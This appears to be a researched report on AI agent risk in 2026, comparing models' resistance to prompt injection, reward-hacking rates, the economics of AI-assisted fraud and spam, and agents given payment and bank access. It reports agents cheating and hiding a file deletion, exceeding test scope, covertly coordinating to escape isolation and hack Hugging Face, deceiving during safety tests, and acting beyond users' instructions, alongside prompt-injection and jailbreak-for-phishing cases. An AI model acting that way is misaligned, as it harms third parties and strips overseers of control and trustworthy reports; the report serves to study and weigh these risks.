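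Comparing two models from the same family is more informative, because the same company has usually trained them in similar ways. The Claude figures below come from the second competition and the others from *INFUSE*.

| Family | Attack success, weaker model | Attack success, stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 1.3% (Haiku) | 0.5% (Opus) |
| Gemma 3 | 18.7% (12 billion parameters) | 13.8% (27 billion) |
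| Llama 3 | 29.9% (3 billion) | 22.0% (8 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 20.9% (14 billion) | 25.7% (32 billion) |
| GPT-5 | 8.4% (Nano) | 26.3% (GPT-5) |

The stronger model resisted planted instructions better in three families and worse in two. GPT-5 often treated these instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so many of those users would have had no obvious reason to suspect anything, whereas a less capable agent might have failed in a way they noticed.

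Some tests show a much stronger link. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured how often planted text corrupted the compliance documents that five models produced. The attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three small open models with seven or eight billion parameters, 55.8% of the time on GPT-4o and 10.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5. These results are consistent with weak models being easy to fool, but the test covered document processing rather than agents. Claude Sonnet 5 is also much newer than the other models and comes from a company that has worked on this problem for years.

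The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, also partly supports the link. Reflection tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, against one fixed attack in two sets of tasks. The four that score highest on a separate test of command-line work (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max) followed the planted instruction at most 0.6% of the time. The older GPT-OSS-120B followed it in 32.5% of runs on one set and 38.6% on the other. But Inkling 1T, one of the largest models tested, was the most vulnerable, at 43.4% and 45.4%.

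A weak model can also have a low attack success rate because it fails at most tasks, including the attacker's. Attacks on Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded only 1.2% of the time on the first set of tasks and 4.6% on the second, but on the second set the model completed only about a fifth of its tasks even without an attack. Reflection notes that the model's low rate is partly due to it not acting at all. Attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo in *INFUSE* also had a below-average success rate, and that model completed only 17.5% of its ordinary tasks. Failing this often does provide some protection, but few people would keep using such an agent.

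How well a model resists attacks seems to depend more on which company made it than on how strong it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same score on the science test in the second competition, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the model's family and how its developer trained it. A company apparently has to work on resistance, and it can do so for a weak model as well as a strong one.

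Attackers may not have to do much work themselves, because an attack that someone else develops against a well-defended agent is likely to work on poorly defended ones too. When researchers reran successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten the much more vulnerable Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same asymmetry.

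### Do weaker models cheat more?

An agent can also go wrong without anyone manipulating it. In reward hacking, it finds a shortcut that appears to complete the task without properly doing it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An agent would need no more skill to do the same in a family's photo library.

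That test is part of Gray Swan's tracker, which has put 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, repeating each variant five times. Gray Swan and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, give these rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
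| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating appears at first to fall as capability rises. Two of the strongest public models are among those that cheated least, and the worst result came from a model in Flash, Google's line of faster and cheaper models. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also did badly. This is some evidence against the assumption that cheap agents are harmless.

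However, the seven best results all came from OpenAI and Anthropic models, so it is hard to separate the effect of a model's strength from the effect of its developer's training. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated equally often, although Fable is the stronger model.

However, according to Forkast, the evaluation organisation METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's strongest models in mid-2026, than in any public model it had evaluated before. Only months later, OpenAI's next generation had the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test. METR and Gray Swan used different tasks, so their results don't measure the size of the improvement. But they suggest that a strong model can cheat a lot or a little, depending on how its developer trains it.

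The rates also don't measure how much damage each case of cheating does. The UK AI Security Institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of a cybersecurity test or did something the rules prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor could miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences could grow with capability even if the rate stays the same. More capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm when they work.

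*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating in small matters predicts behaviour in large ones. There is some evidence for this. According to InternetUA, Anthropic research from August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If the view is right, it helps the companies' case for early release, because developers could learn about grave failures by watching trivial ones. But they would only need someone to watch an agent that tends to cheat, which doesn't require millions of users.

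### Why did the gravest incidents involve strong models?

The best evidence that weakness makes agents safer comes from the worst agent incidents of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing internally spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents joined the attack.

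The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Together they achieved things none could have achieved alone.

There have been other cases. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported that agents running on the two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation.

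Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which failed most of its computer tasks in 2024, could hardly have sustained a coordinated attack for days. Anthropic was therefore right to expect the worst single event to be more serious with later models than with its first agent. The incidents also did not depend on mass use, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no consumers. They are evidence about capability and about how well a developer contains its agents. The number of agents mattered too, but a single company had started all of them.

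The gravest known incidents don't show that weak agents are harmless, for two reasons. First, developers gave the strong models involved hacking tests and enough computing power to run over a thousand agents at once, and nobody has put weak models in the same position and kept a comparable record of the results. Second, everyday mistakes rarely make the news, so ranking the gravest known incidents is almost no help in estimating total harm.

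The breach also raises doubts about how well lessons from weak agents carry over to stronger ones. OpenAI had been releasing agents for a year and a half by then, and what it had learned from them was not enough to prevent the breach. The breach might have been worse without those lessons. But Operator's early users were buying groceries one browser at a time, and it is hard to see how that could have revealed that agents would set up a secret message board.

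### Is safety a property of the model at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that AI safety is not a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on context the model doesn't have. For example, a persuasive email could advertise a shop or help steal passwords, and the model has no way to distinguish the two if the sender adds the harmful link later. They concluded that many defences, such as email filters, have to be outside the model.

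That argument is mainly about misuse of models that produce text, and agents change it somewhat. An agent that sends the email itself may be able to see the link and the recipient list, so it has a better chance than a chatbot of recognising a fraud. But it also has access to an account, and its risk depends on what is in that account and which actions it can take without asking.

One way to test the argument is to keep the model fixed and change the program around it. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in one agent program and repeated them in two others, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456, or 22%, succeeded again. Part of this drop is probably chance, because an attack that worked once won't always work again, even in the same program. Dziemian and colleagues saw this when they reran attacks on the same models those attacks had originally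 beaten. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though, since at least half of the attacks succeeded again even on the most resistant models in their competition.

Reflection made an even smaller change, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. It added a short policy to the agent's instructions, telling it to treat outside content as data and ignore any instructions there. The attack success rate for Inkling 1T fell from 43.4% to 1.1% on one set of tasks and from 45.4% to 4.6% on the other, with no loss of performance on ordinary tasks. This removed most of the difference between the worst model in the comparison and the best. However, the attack was the same every time, and CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% suggests that such defences may do worse against people who adapt.

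Other agents around an agent can also affect how it behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing one agent by itself would have revealed almost none of this cheating.

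Changing the model while keeping its surroundings fixed also makes a large difference. In Reflection's tests without the added policy, the same attack in the same agent program succeeded between 0% and 45% of the time, depending on the model. In the second competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant. So the choice of model matters, though Narayanan and Kapoor are right if they mean that nobody can judge an agent's safety from its model alone.

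What an agent can access affects how much harm it can do, whether its model is weak or strong. When a company connects an agent that developers have tried only on dummy accounts to customers' real email, an instruction planted by an attacker can do much more damage, even though the model hasn't changed. A test meant to justify the wider release has to cover the whole agent, with the permissions customers will give it and against attackers who have had time to study it.

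## How much do cheap agents add to fraud and spam?

Anyone can run an agent, so a criminal doesn't have to hijack someone else's, and the agent doesn't need one of the best models. Many frauds work by reaching a very large number of people, and they can succeed even if nearly everyone ignores the message. In 2024, Anthropic named fraud and spam as threats that computer use might make easier. How much easier depends mostly on costs.

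The profit from a scam is roughly

messages × response rate × takings per victim − cost of sending − cost of handling replies,

where the response rate is the share of recipients who end up paying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang sends 1 million messages, that 1 recipient in 10,000 pays, and that each victim loses $500. The gang takes $50,000 from 100 victims. If a person writes each message at a labour cost of $1, the campaign costs $1 million and fails badly. Better writing would not rescue it, since even a response rate ten times as high would bring in only $500,000. If software writes the messages for a tenth of a cent each, the same campaign costs $1,000 and makes $49,000.

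But the gang also has to collect the money. Suppose it can cash out only 20 payments before banks close the accounts it uses.

| Campaign | Takings | Cost of sending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million messages at $1 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | −$950,000 |
| 1 million messages at 0.1 cents | $50,000 | $1,000 | $49,000 |
| The same, with 20 payments cashed out | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| 10 million messages at 0.1 cents, with 20 payments cashed out | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

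With the limit in place, cheap messages still turn a loss into a profit, but the gang would earn the most by sending only 200,000, enough to find its 20 victims.

The table leaves out the cost of handling replies, which agents probably affect most. Criminals could already send identical emails for almost nothing, so an agent adds little to that kind of spam. But conversations take a worker's time. If 1,000 people reply and each needs ten hours of attention from a worker paid $5 an hour, handling the replies costs $50,000, leaving no profit. An agent that did the same work for $1 per reply would cost $1,000.

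Some gangs already keep labor costs down by forcing people to work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a relationship with the victim before exploiting it, as the work of trafficked or coerced people who each manage dozens of conversations at once. Agents would save these gangs less money than if they paid normal wages. Agents might make more difference to a newcomer who has no captive workers.

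### How well do AI-written scams work?

Even fairly old models can write convincing phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into clicking a harmful link. In 2024, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested personalised phishing emails on 101 people in four groups. For one group, agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked up each target online and wrote the emails. 54% of those recipients clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the AI and the experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote effective phishing emails even though it failed most of its computer tasks that year.

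*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports a trial on 108 older volunteers in California, who had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Each received one to three AI-written phishing emails, and 11% fell for one. That is about 12 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 18%. One of the successful emails came from Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI, even though the request openly stated a malicious purpose. The trial had no comparison group that received emails written by people, and clicking a link is only the first step towards losing money.

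Personalisation seems to account for much of the effect. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a user study in which one group rated 35 AI-written emails and another rated emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The AI-written emails seemed less suspicious. The more personal an AI-written email was, the less suspicious people found it, with a correlation of −0.49. Seven of the ten most suspicious were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. The study measured ratings rather than clicks, and the group that read the AI-written emails knew slightly less about phishing. Agents weaken the trade-off criminals used to face between sending a few tailored messages and many generic ones, which existed because researching each target took a person's time.

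The best comparison between an agent and a person in a long conversation comes from the romance-baiting study, in which participants chatted with an AI agent and with human operators without knowing that one partner was an AI. They trusted the agent more (p = 0.007). They also carried out a task the agent requested 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operators. If that advantage carried over to real scams, agents would increase scammers' takings as well as reduce their costs. This is far from certain, because handing over one's savings is much harder than doing a chat partner a small favour, and the risk of losing money gives people more reason to be suspicious.

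### What have the authorities seen?

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. The NCSC was describing break-ins to organisations' computers rather than scams, though stolen data can be used for fraud. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model run hacking tools by itself. Security professionals originally designed these programs for authorised test attacks.

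*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Compared with people working without them, the frameworks were quicker, searched more exhaustively and learned from failures immediately. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and they gave a typical attacker no new capabilities. The NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

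This is a fairly direct example of harm from AI being cheap rather than highly capable. It is weaker evidence about weak models, because the NCSC did not name the models involved, and resold access could be access to the strongest ones. The agency also gave no count, so the size of the rise is unclear. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts were not yet seeing exploitation grow in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Both statements can be true, because attacks can rise markedly and still lag far behind the number of exploitable flaws.

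AI companies publish their own accounts of misuse, which are useful because they name the model. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Claude's help in writing emotionally convincing messages for romance scams. Nobody knows how many victims those users reached. Companies can see only their own services, so their reports don't cover criminals who download an open model and run it themselves. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out that the companies generally don't release the underlying data, and that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

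### How much of the money lost to fraud involves AI?

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the clearest official figure. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) and $893 million in losses (4.3%) were linked to AI.

News reports break down the FBI's data by type of fraud. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the figure for investment scams. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives the figures for romance scams and business email compromise, in which criminals use email to get a company to pay them. PPC Land gives the figure for fake jobs.

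| Type of fraud | All reported losses | AI-linked losses | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | over $30 million | about 1% |
| Romance | $929 million | $19 million | about 2% |
| Employment | $363 million | almost $13 million | about 3.5% |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

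Business email compromise and romance scams rely on convincing text, which language models write well, yet they have the lowest AI-linked shares in the table. These criminals may have little use for AI, but it seems at least as likely that victims can't tell when they use it. Someone who learns that a celebrity video was fake will mention AI in the complaint, but someone who received a well-written email has little reason to. The FBI warned that its AI figures might be too low. Some could also be too high, because a complaint can mention AI even if the scam would have worked without it.

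The average AI-linked complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699. Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-linked losses, and the average investment complaint, with or without AI, involved a loss of almost $120,000. The higher average for AI-linked complaints therefore does not mean that AI doubles what a scammer can take.

In the FBI's figures, total losses from internet crime rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. Even if every AI-linked dollar had been an additional loss that year, AI would explain only about a fifth of the increase. On these figures alone, most of the growth came from something other than AI, though a large undercount of AI-linked losses would change that conclusion.

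No other official total counts AI-enabled fraud separately. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, recorded about $16 billion in reported losses from all kinds of fraud in 2025, roughly 25% more than in 2024. Its database includes reports from other government agencies, so this total can't simply be added to the FBI's. The FTC estimated that fraud in 2024 could have cost as much as $195.9 billion including unreported losses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

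The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, extrapolating from FBI data. The advocacy group's estimates of total losses and AI-enabled losses are both about seven times the FBI's figures, so they provide little independent evidence about AI's share.

AI does not seem to have shifted losses much towards older people either. AARP, the US organisation for older adults, reports that older people lost $352 million, or 39% of the AI-linked total. People aged 60 and over suffered about 37% of all losses reported to the FBI.

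Even the FBI's AI figure covers much more than agents. It includes fake videos that promote investments and cloned voices used in calls from a supposed relative in distress, and a criminal can make either without an agent. So the official figures can't yet show how much money people have lost because agents made fraud cheaper.

### Why might the increase be small?

Sceptics have a good case that AI has changed fraud less than the experiments suggest. Hughes and colleagues studied discussions on underground cybercrime forums after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and read more than 3,000 of the threads closely. Criminals were very interested in AI but found limited uses for it. Most of their business already ran on ready-made scripts, templates and bots, so a chatbot often replaced something that was already cheap. Beginners who tried to write hacking tools with AI mostly struggled and were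 better served by ready-made scripts.

The forums' "dark AI" products, chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safety restrictions, were also disappointing. People who said they had developed one of the best known admitted it was just an unrestricted chatbot. It ran on GPT-J, a freely available model with six billion parameters. They wrote that anyone could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT, and users found little practical value in the product. This is somewhat reassuring about very weak models, at least for technical crime.

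Where criminals did adopt AI, they mostly used it in schemes that earn very little per attempt and were already heavily automated, such as social media bot networks, websites that exist only to collect advertising money, and some romance scams. This fits the profit formula, because a small saving per message matters most in these businesses. Many of these schemes still needed a lot of human work. A forum user noted that a chatbot handling romance conversations was easy to spot if the victim asked it a complicated question.

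More volume can also reduce the response rate. Romance scammers on the forums complained that people had become warier of automated messages and that some potential victims now turned to chatbots for companionship. In the example, if competing gangs sent so many messages that only 1 recipient in 100,000 paid, the million messages would bring in $5,000 instead of $50,000. Some forum members advised returning to fewer, more personal conversations at higher prices.

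**Cashing out** is probably the most important limit. A criminal who persuades someone to pay still has to turn the payment into money authorities can't trace or freeze, for example by passing it through other people's bank accounts or mixing it with other cryptocurrency. Hughes and colleagues list this among the "boring" logistical tasks that stop criminal businesses from growing. They found no market on the forums for AI services that would automate it.

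Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, found a similar pattern on Dread, a large English-language forum on the dark web. They searched 373,024 posts and comments in nine fraud-related communities for 32 AI terms. Only 1,102, or 0.3%, matched, though mentions of AI became about 20 times as frequent after ChatGPT's release. Of the matches, 682 were in the hacking community and five were in the community for laundering money and cashing out. Posts in the laundering community also attracted the most replies, which the researchers attribute to the complexity of the work. Mentions are a crude measure of use, since a person who has a chatbot write emails has no need to say so. But if agents had made cashing out easy, people in that community would presumably have talked about it more than five times.

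Criminals can collect only so much money, but that limit can change. The FBI recorded $11.4 billion of losses involving cryptocurrency in 2025, more than half the total, and those payments avoid some of the obstacles that banks create. Victims reported 26% more in losses than the year before, so criminals as a group had not yet reached the limit. Agents can also help a gang that has reached its own limit. If the gang can take only 20 payments, it can have agents talk to every potential victim and then pursue only the 20 richest. If those victims paid $2,000 each instead of $500, the gang would collect $40,000 instead of $10,000.

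The forum evidence has two other gaps. Public forums attract small-time criminals, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the more professional use of AI in fraud probably happens elsewhere. Neither study covers the rise that the NCSC observed from September, because the Dread data end in January 2026 and Hughes and colleagues' data end on 10 July. Hughes and colleagues did find that in the first half of 2026 forum members widely adopted Claude for ordinary programming and more people offered resold access to it, though many of those offers were scams.

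### Can defenders automate too?

Defenders already operate on a much larger scale than most attackers. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cites a report by the security company Zscaler that analysed over two billion blocked phishing attempts from 2024. Good filters reduce the response rate for every gang at once. Suppose a gang spends $1,000 on sending messages that would bring in 100 victims at $500 each. A filter that stopped 99% of the messages would leave the gang with one victim and $500, less than it spent.

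AI weakens some of these filters. They often recognise text or patterns of activity that criminals reuse across thousands of messages, and a language model can word each message differently. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how organisations can also use AI to strengthen their systems and detect threats. The NCSC also described the offensive frameworks of autumn 2026 as "noisy", meaning they left plenty of traces for defenders to find, though later versions may be stealthier.

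AI companies' own restrictions also appear to help. Forum users told one another that since late 2024, jailbreaks had usually worked for only a few days or a week. A determined person could find another, but Hughes and colleagues argue that the repeated effort raises costs enough to discourage large operations. Under the formula, a restriction that adds a few cents to each message can ruin a scheme that breaks even at five cents, even if it never stops a patient attacker. Open models are harder to restrict once downloaded, so forum users turned to them, but found them slower and less useful.

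Attackers still seem to have the advantage. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the agency, expects AI to benefit attackers more in the short term because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. Part of the reason is presumably that a defender's mistakes can do much more harm. An attacker's agent that fails 99 times in 100 wastes only a little computing, but a defender's agent could hurt people if it wrongly shut down a hospital's network.

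### Who pays for spam that breaks no law?

People who send unwanted messages without stealing anything have no cash-out problem, and they have little reason to consider the burden on everyone else. Suppose a business has an agent send a million sales emails at a tenth of a cent each, and each recipient spends five seconds reading and deleting one. The sender pays $1,000. The recipients lose about 1,400 hours in total, worth $28,000 at $20 an hour. If the emails bring in $2,000, the sender has doubled its money and will probably repeat the campaign.

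Some software projects pay rewards to people who report security flaws, and an AI model can produce a plausible report in minutes. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated junk. Only about 5% of all the reports identified a real vulnerability. The project received only about two reports a week, but each one occupied three or four members of its seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

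In this case, the weakness of the models made the harm worse, because a false report takes as long to check as a true one and is worth nothing. By November 2026, AI was finding many real flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. Real reports also take time to deal with, but they lead to safer software. A better model can therefore turn some of this spam into useful reports, if the people sending them pay for that model.

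The effect of AI agents on job applications is harder to judge. *The New York Times* reported in June 2025 that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, over 45% more than a year earlier. AI tools that write and submit applications probably contributed, but the figure doesn't separate their effect from that of a difficult job market. Employers have to read or filter the extra applications, and applicants are worse off too. When everybody applies for five times as many jobs, each application has about a fifth of the chance of success, and anyone who still writes their own is at a disadvantage.

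Agents could also increase the number of phone calls businesses receive. An agent can wait on hold without taking up the user's time, so someone who would have called two insurers for a quote might have it call twenty. At most one of those insurers would make a sale, and the others would pay staff to answer a call that earned them nothing. Insurers would probably respond by using their own agents to answer calls, which would cut their costs but make it harder for human callers to reach a person.

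Hughes and colleagues found this kind of spam even on several cybercrime forums, which were struggling with waves of low-quality posts, many clearly written by chatbots, from members trying to build a reputation. One member complained that there were plenty of websites for talking to an AI and that people came to the forum for human company. Other members were filling the wider web with similar material. One described scraping a directory of local doctors and having a language model turn the entries into sentences, so that a site with almost no original content became hundreds of pages that could carry advertising. Any model that can write a grammatical sentence can do this, and it harms people searching for a doctor.

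## What can go wrong when agents use real accounts and spend real money?

An agent's user has often already given it a way to pay, whereas a scammer has to persuade a victim to hand over money. Many users also give their agents logins to email, shops and sometimes a bank. How much they can lose depends partly on how often the agent makes mistakes and partly on what those payment methods and logins allow it to do.

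### What can Muse and Dots do?

Two consumer agents brought this kind of access to a mass audience in autumn 2026. Meta launched Muse, which runs on its Muse Spark models, on 8 September. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that consumers in Europe were still waiting for Muse in early December.

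In late September, OpenAI unveiled Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI first offered them on its $100-a-month Pro plan and extended them to the $20 Plus plan on 2 December. A dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a shop has cut the price of the user's new TV by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

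Dots originally relied on GPT-6 Astra, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. In November, OpenAI began sending some tasks to models that need less computing power, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It says Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on demanding everyday tasks. Terra was the hardest model to break in Gray Swan's November competition, so cheaper models aren't necessarily easier to fool.

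None of these models is weak by either definition, but OpenAI still spent two months refining Dots with Pro subscribers before opening them to a larger group.

### Where can a purchase go wrong?

Suppose a user asks a dot to buy wireless headphones for under $150. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for agents to pay, initially for Pro subscribers in the US. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes how the payment works. From start to finish, the purchase would go roughly like this:

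1. The user gives the instruction. It might leave out something important, such as that the user doesn't want a refurbished pair.
2. The user gives the agent access, by adding a card to the wallet and perhaps by approving a saved login to a shop. The permission can easily be too broad, because a shop login may also expose past orders, home addresses and other saved cards.
3. The agent chooses a product. It might confuse two model numbers, or a dishonest seller might use prompt injection to steer it towards an overpriced pair.
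4. The user reviews the item, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. A user in a hurry might approve the wrong pair.
5. The card network provides a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The shop charges the token, so neither the shop nor the agent gets the real card details.
6. The user's bank accepts or declines the charge. It can look for signs of fraud, but a payment for the wrong headphones looks just like a payment for the right ones.
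7. The shop sends the headphones, or sends something else by mistake.
8. If the user is unhappy, they return the headphones or dispute the charge.

The shop and the bank don't know what the user originally asked for, so the user's approval in step 4 is the last chance for a person to check the order against that request before the money moves. Banks are used to looking for stolen cards, which thieves tend to use in unusual places or for unusual amounts. They may not notice an agent's mistake, because the card, the customer and the shop are all genuine.

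Agents may also make fraud harder to spot. OpenAI says that shops will have to avoid accidentally blocking agents, and that payment and risk systems will have to recognise legitimate purchases by agents. Many of those systems have presumably flagged automated shopping as suspicious until now. Loosening them to let agents shop might also let through more purchases by hijacked agents.

Some purchases may not go through the wallet. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that a dot can use saved logins and that, once the user approves a login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires. If the shop already has a card on file, the dot might be able to order without a new token. OpenAI says it designed dots to ask before a payment or booking, but for orders like these the user depends on the dot to ask.

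### How does access set the size of the loss?

The most an agent can spend depends on what its user has connected. Here are four hypothetical users:

| What the agent can use | Most it can spend |
|---|---|
| A read-only view of a bank account | $0 |
| A single-use card with a $150 limit | $150 |
| A credit card with $5,000 of available credit | $5,000 |
| A full login to an account holding $20,000 | $20,000 |

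These limits are the same whether the agent runs on a weak model or a strong one. Suppose a weak agent with the $150 card wastes the full amount on 1 task in 100, and so loses an average of $1.50 per task, while a strong agent with the full bank login empties the account on 1 task in 5,000, and so loses an average of $4 per task. The strong agent fails one-fiftieth as often, but its average loss is nearly three times as large.

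The model matters a great deal if both agents have the same access. With the full bank login, the weak agent would lose an average of $200 per task. So access sets the maximum loss, and the agent's reliability and resistance to manipulation determine how often its user suffers it. Access is usually easier for companies and users to change today, because lowering a card limit takes a minute and nobody knows how to make a model fifty times as reliable on demand.

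An agent's access can also be broader than it looks. Many websites let people reset a password through an emailed link, so an agent that can read someone's inbox may be able to get into their other accounts. A limit of $150 per purchase still lets an agent spend $15,000 if it can make a hundred purchases. Stronger models are probably better at finding ways around restrictions, so capability can affect the maximum loss too. OpenAI's internal agents found a way around theirs in July, when they broke out of their test environment.

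### What did the banks find?

Some users have given agents the broadest access in the table. In *Scoop*, an investigation published by the news site Axios on 22 October 2026, Mills (2026) found that major US banks were detecting agents they had not vetted inside customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had supplied the username and password. Most banks' rules forbid this, even when the customer wants the agent there.

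Unnamed sources said some banks had tracked agents that phoned call centres or seemed to act beyond their users' instructions. The sources did not say how many cases there were or how much money was lost. Some of these agents may not have exceeded their instructions, because many banks cannot tell whether a customer asked for what an agent did. An unexpected transfer might be an agent's error, an attacker's work or something the customer wanted.

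According to the Axios sources, Morgan Stanley had begun blocking agents from outside companies. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were also restricting agents. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both accounts of Morgan Stanley can be true, because an agent that logs in with its user's permission and does what it was asked is not rogue, even if the bank has not authorised it.

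The report shows that users can give agents access to their accounts faster than banks can decide whether to allow it. The banks did not identify the models, so the report is not evidence that weak agents are worse than strong ones.

A month earlier, a coalition of global banks had warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reports that they were concerned the technology was getting ahead of consumer protections and industry standards. The banks have a stake in this because they may have to refund customers or handle complaints, and they might prefer customers to use the banks' own apps. But their warning is consistent with the weakness in the purchase above, where the bank has no record of the original instruction.

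Most banks have allowed agents read-only access or are moving towards it, and they already offer it to budgeting apps such as Quicken. Anyone who has a customer's password can generally do whatever the customer can do online, but a bank can instead give an agent permission only to view transactions. The agent can then still spot a forgotten subscription, but it cannot send the rent to the wrong person.

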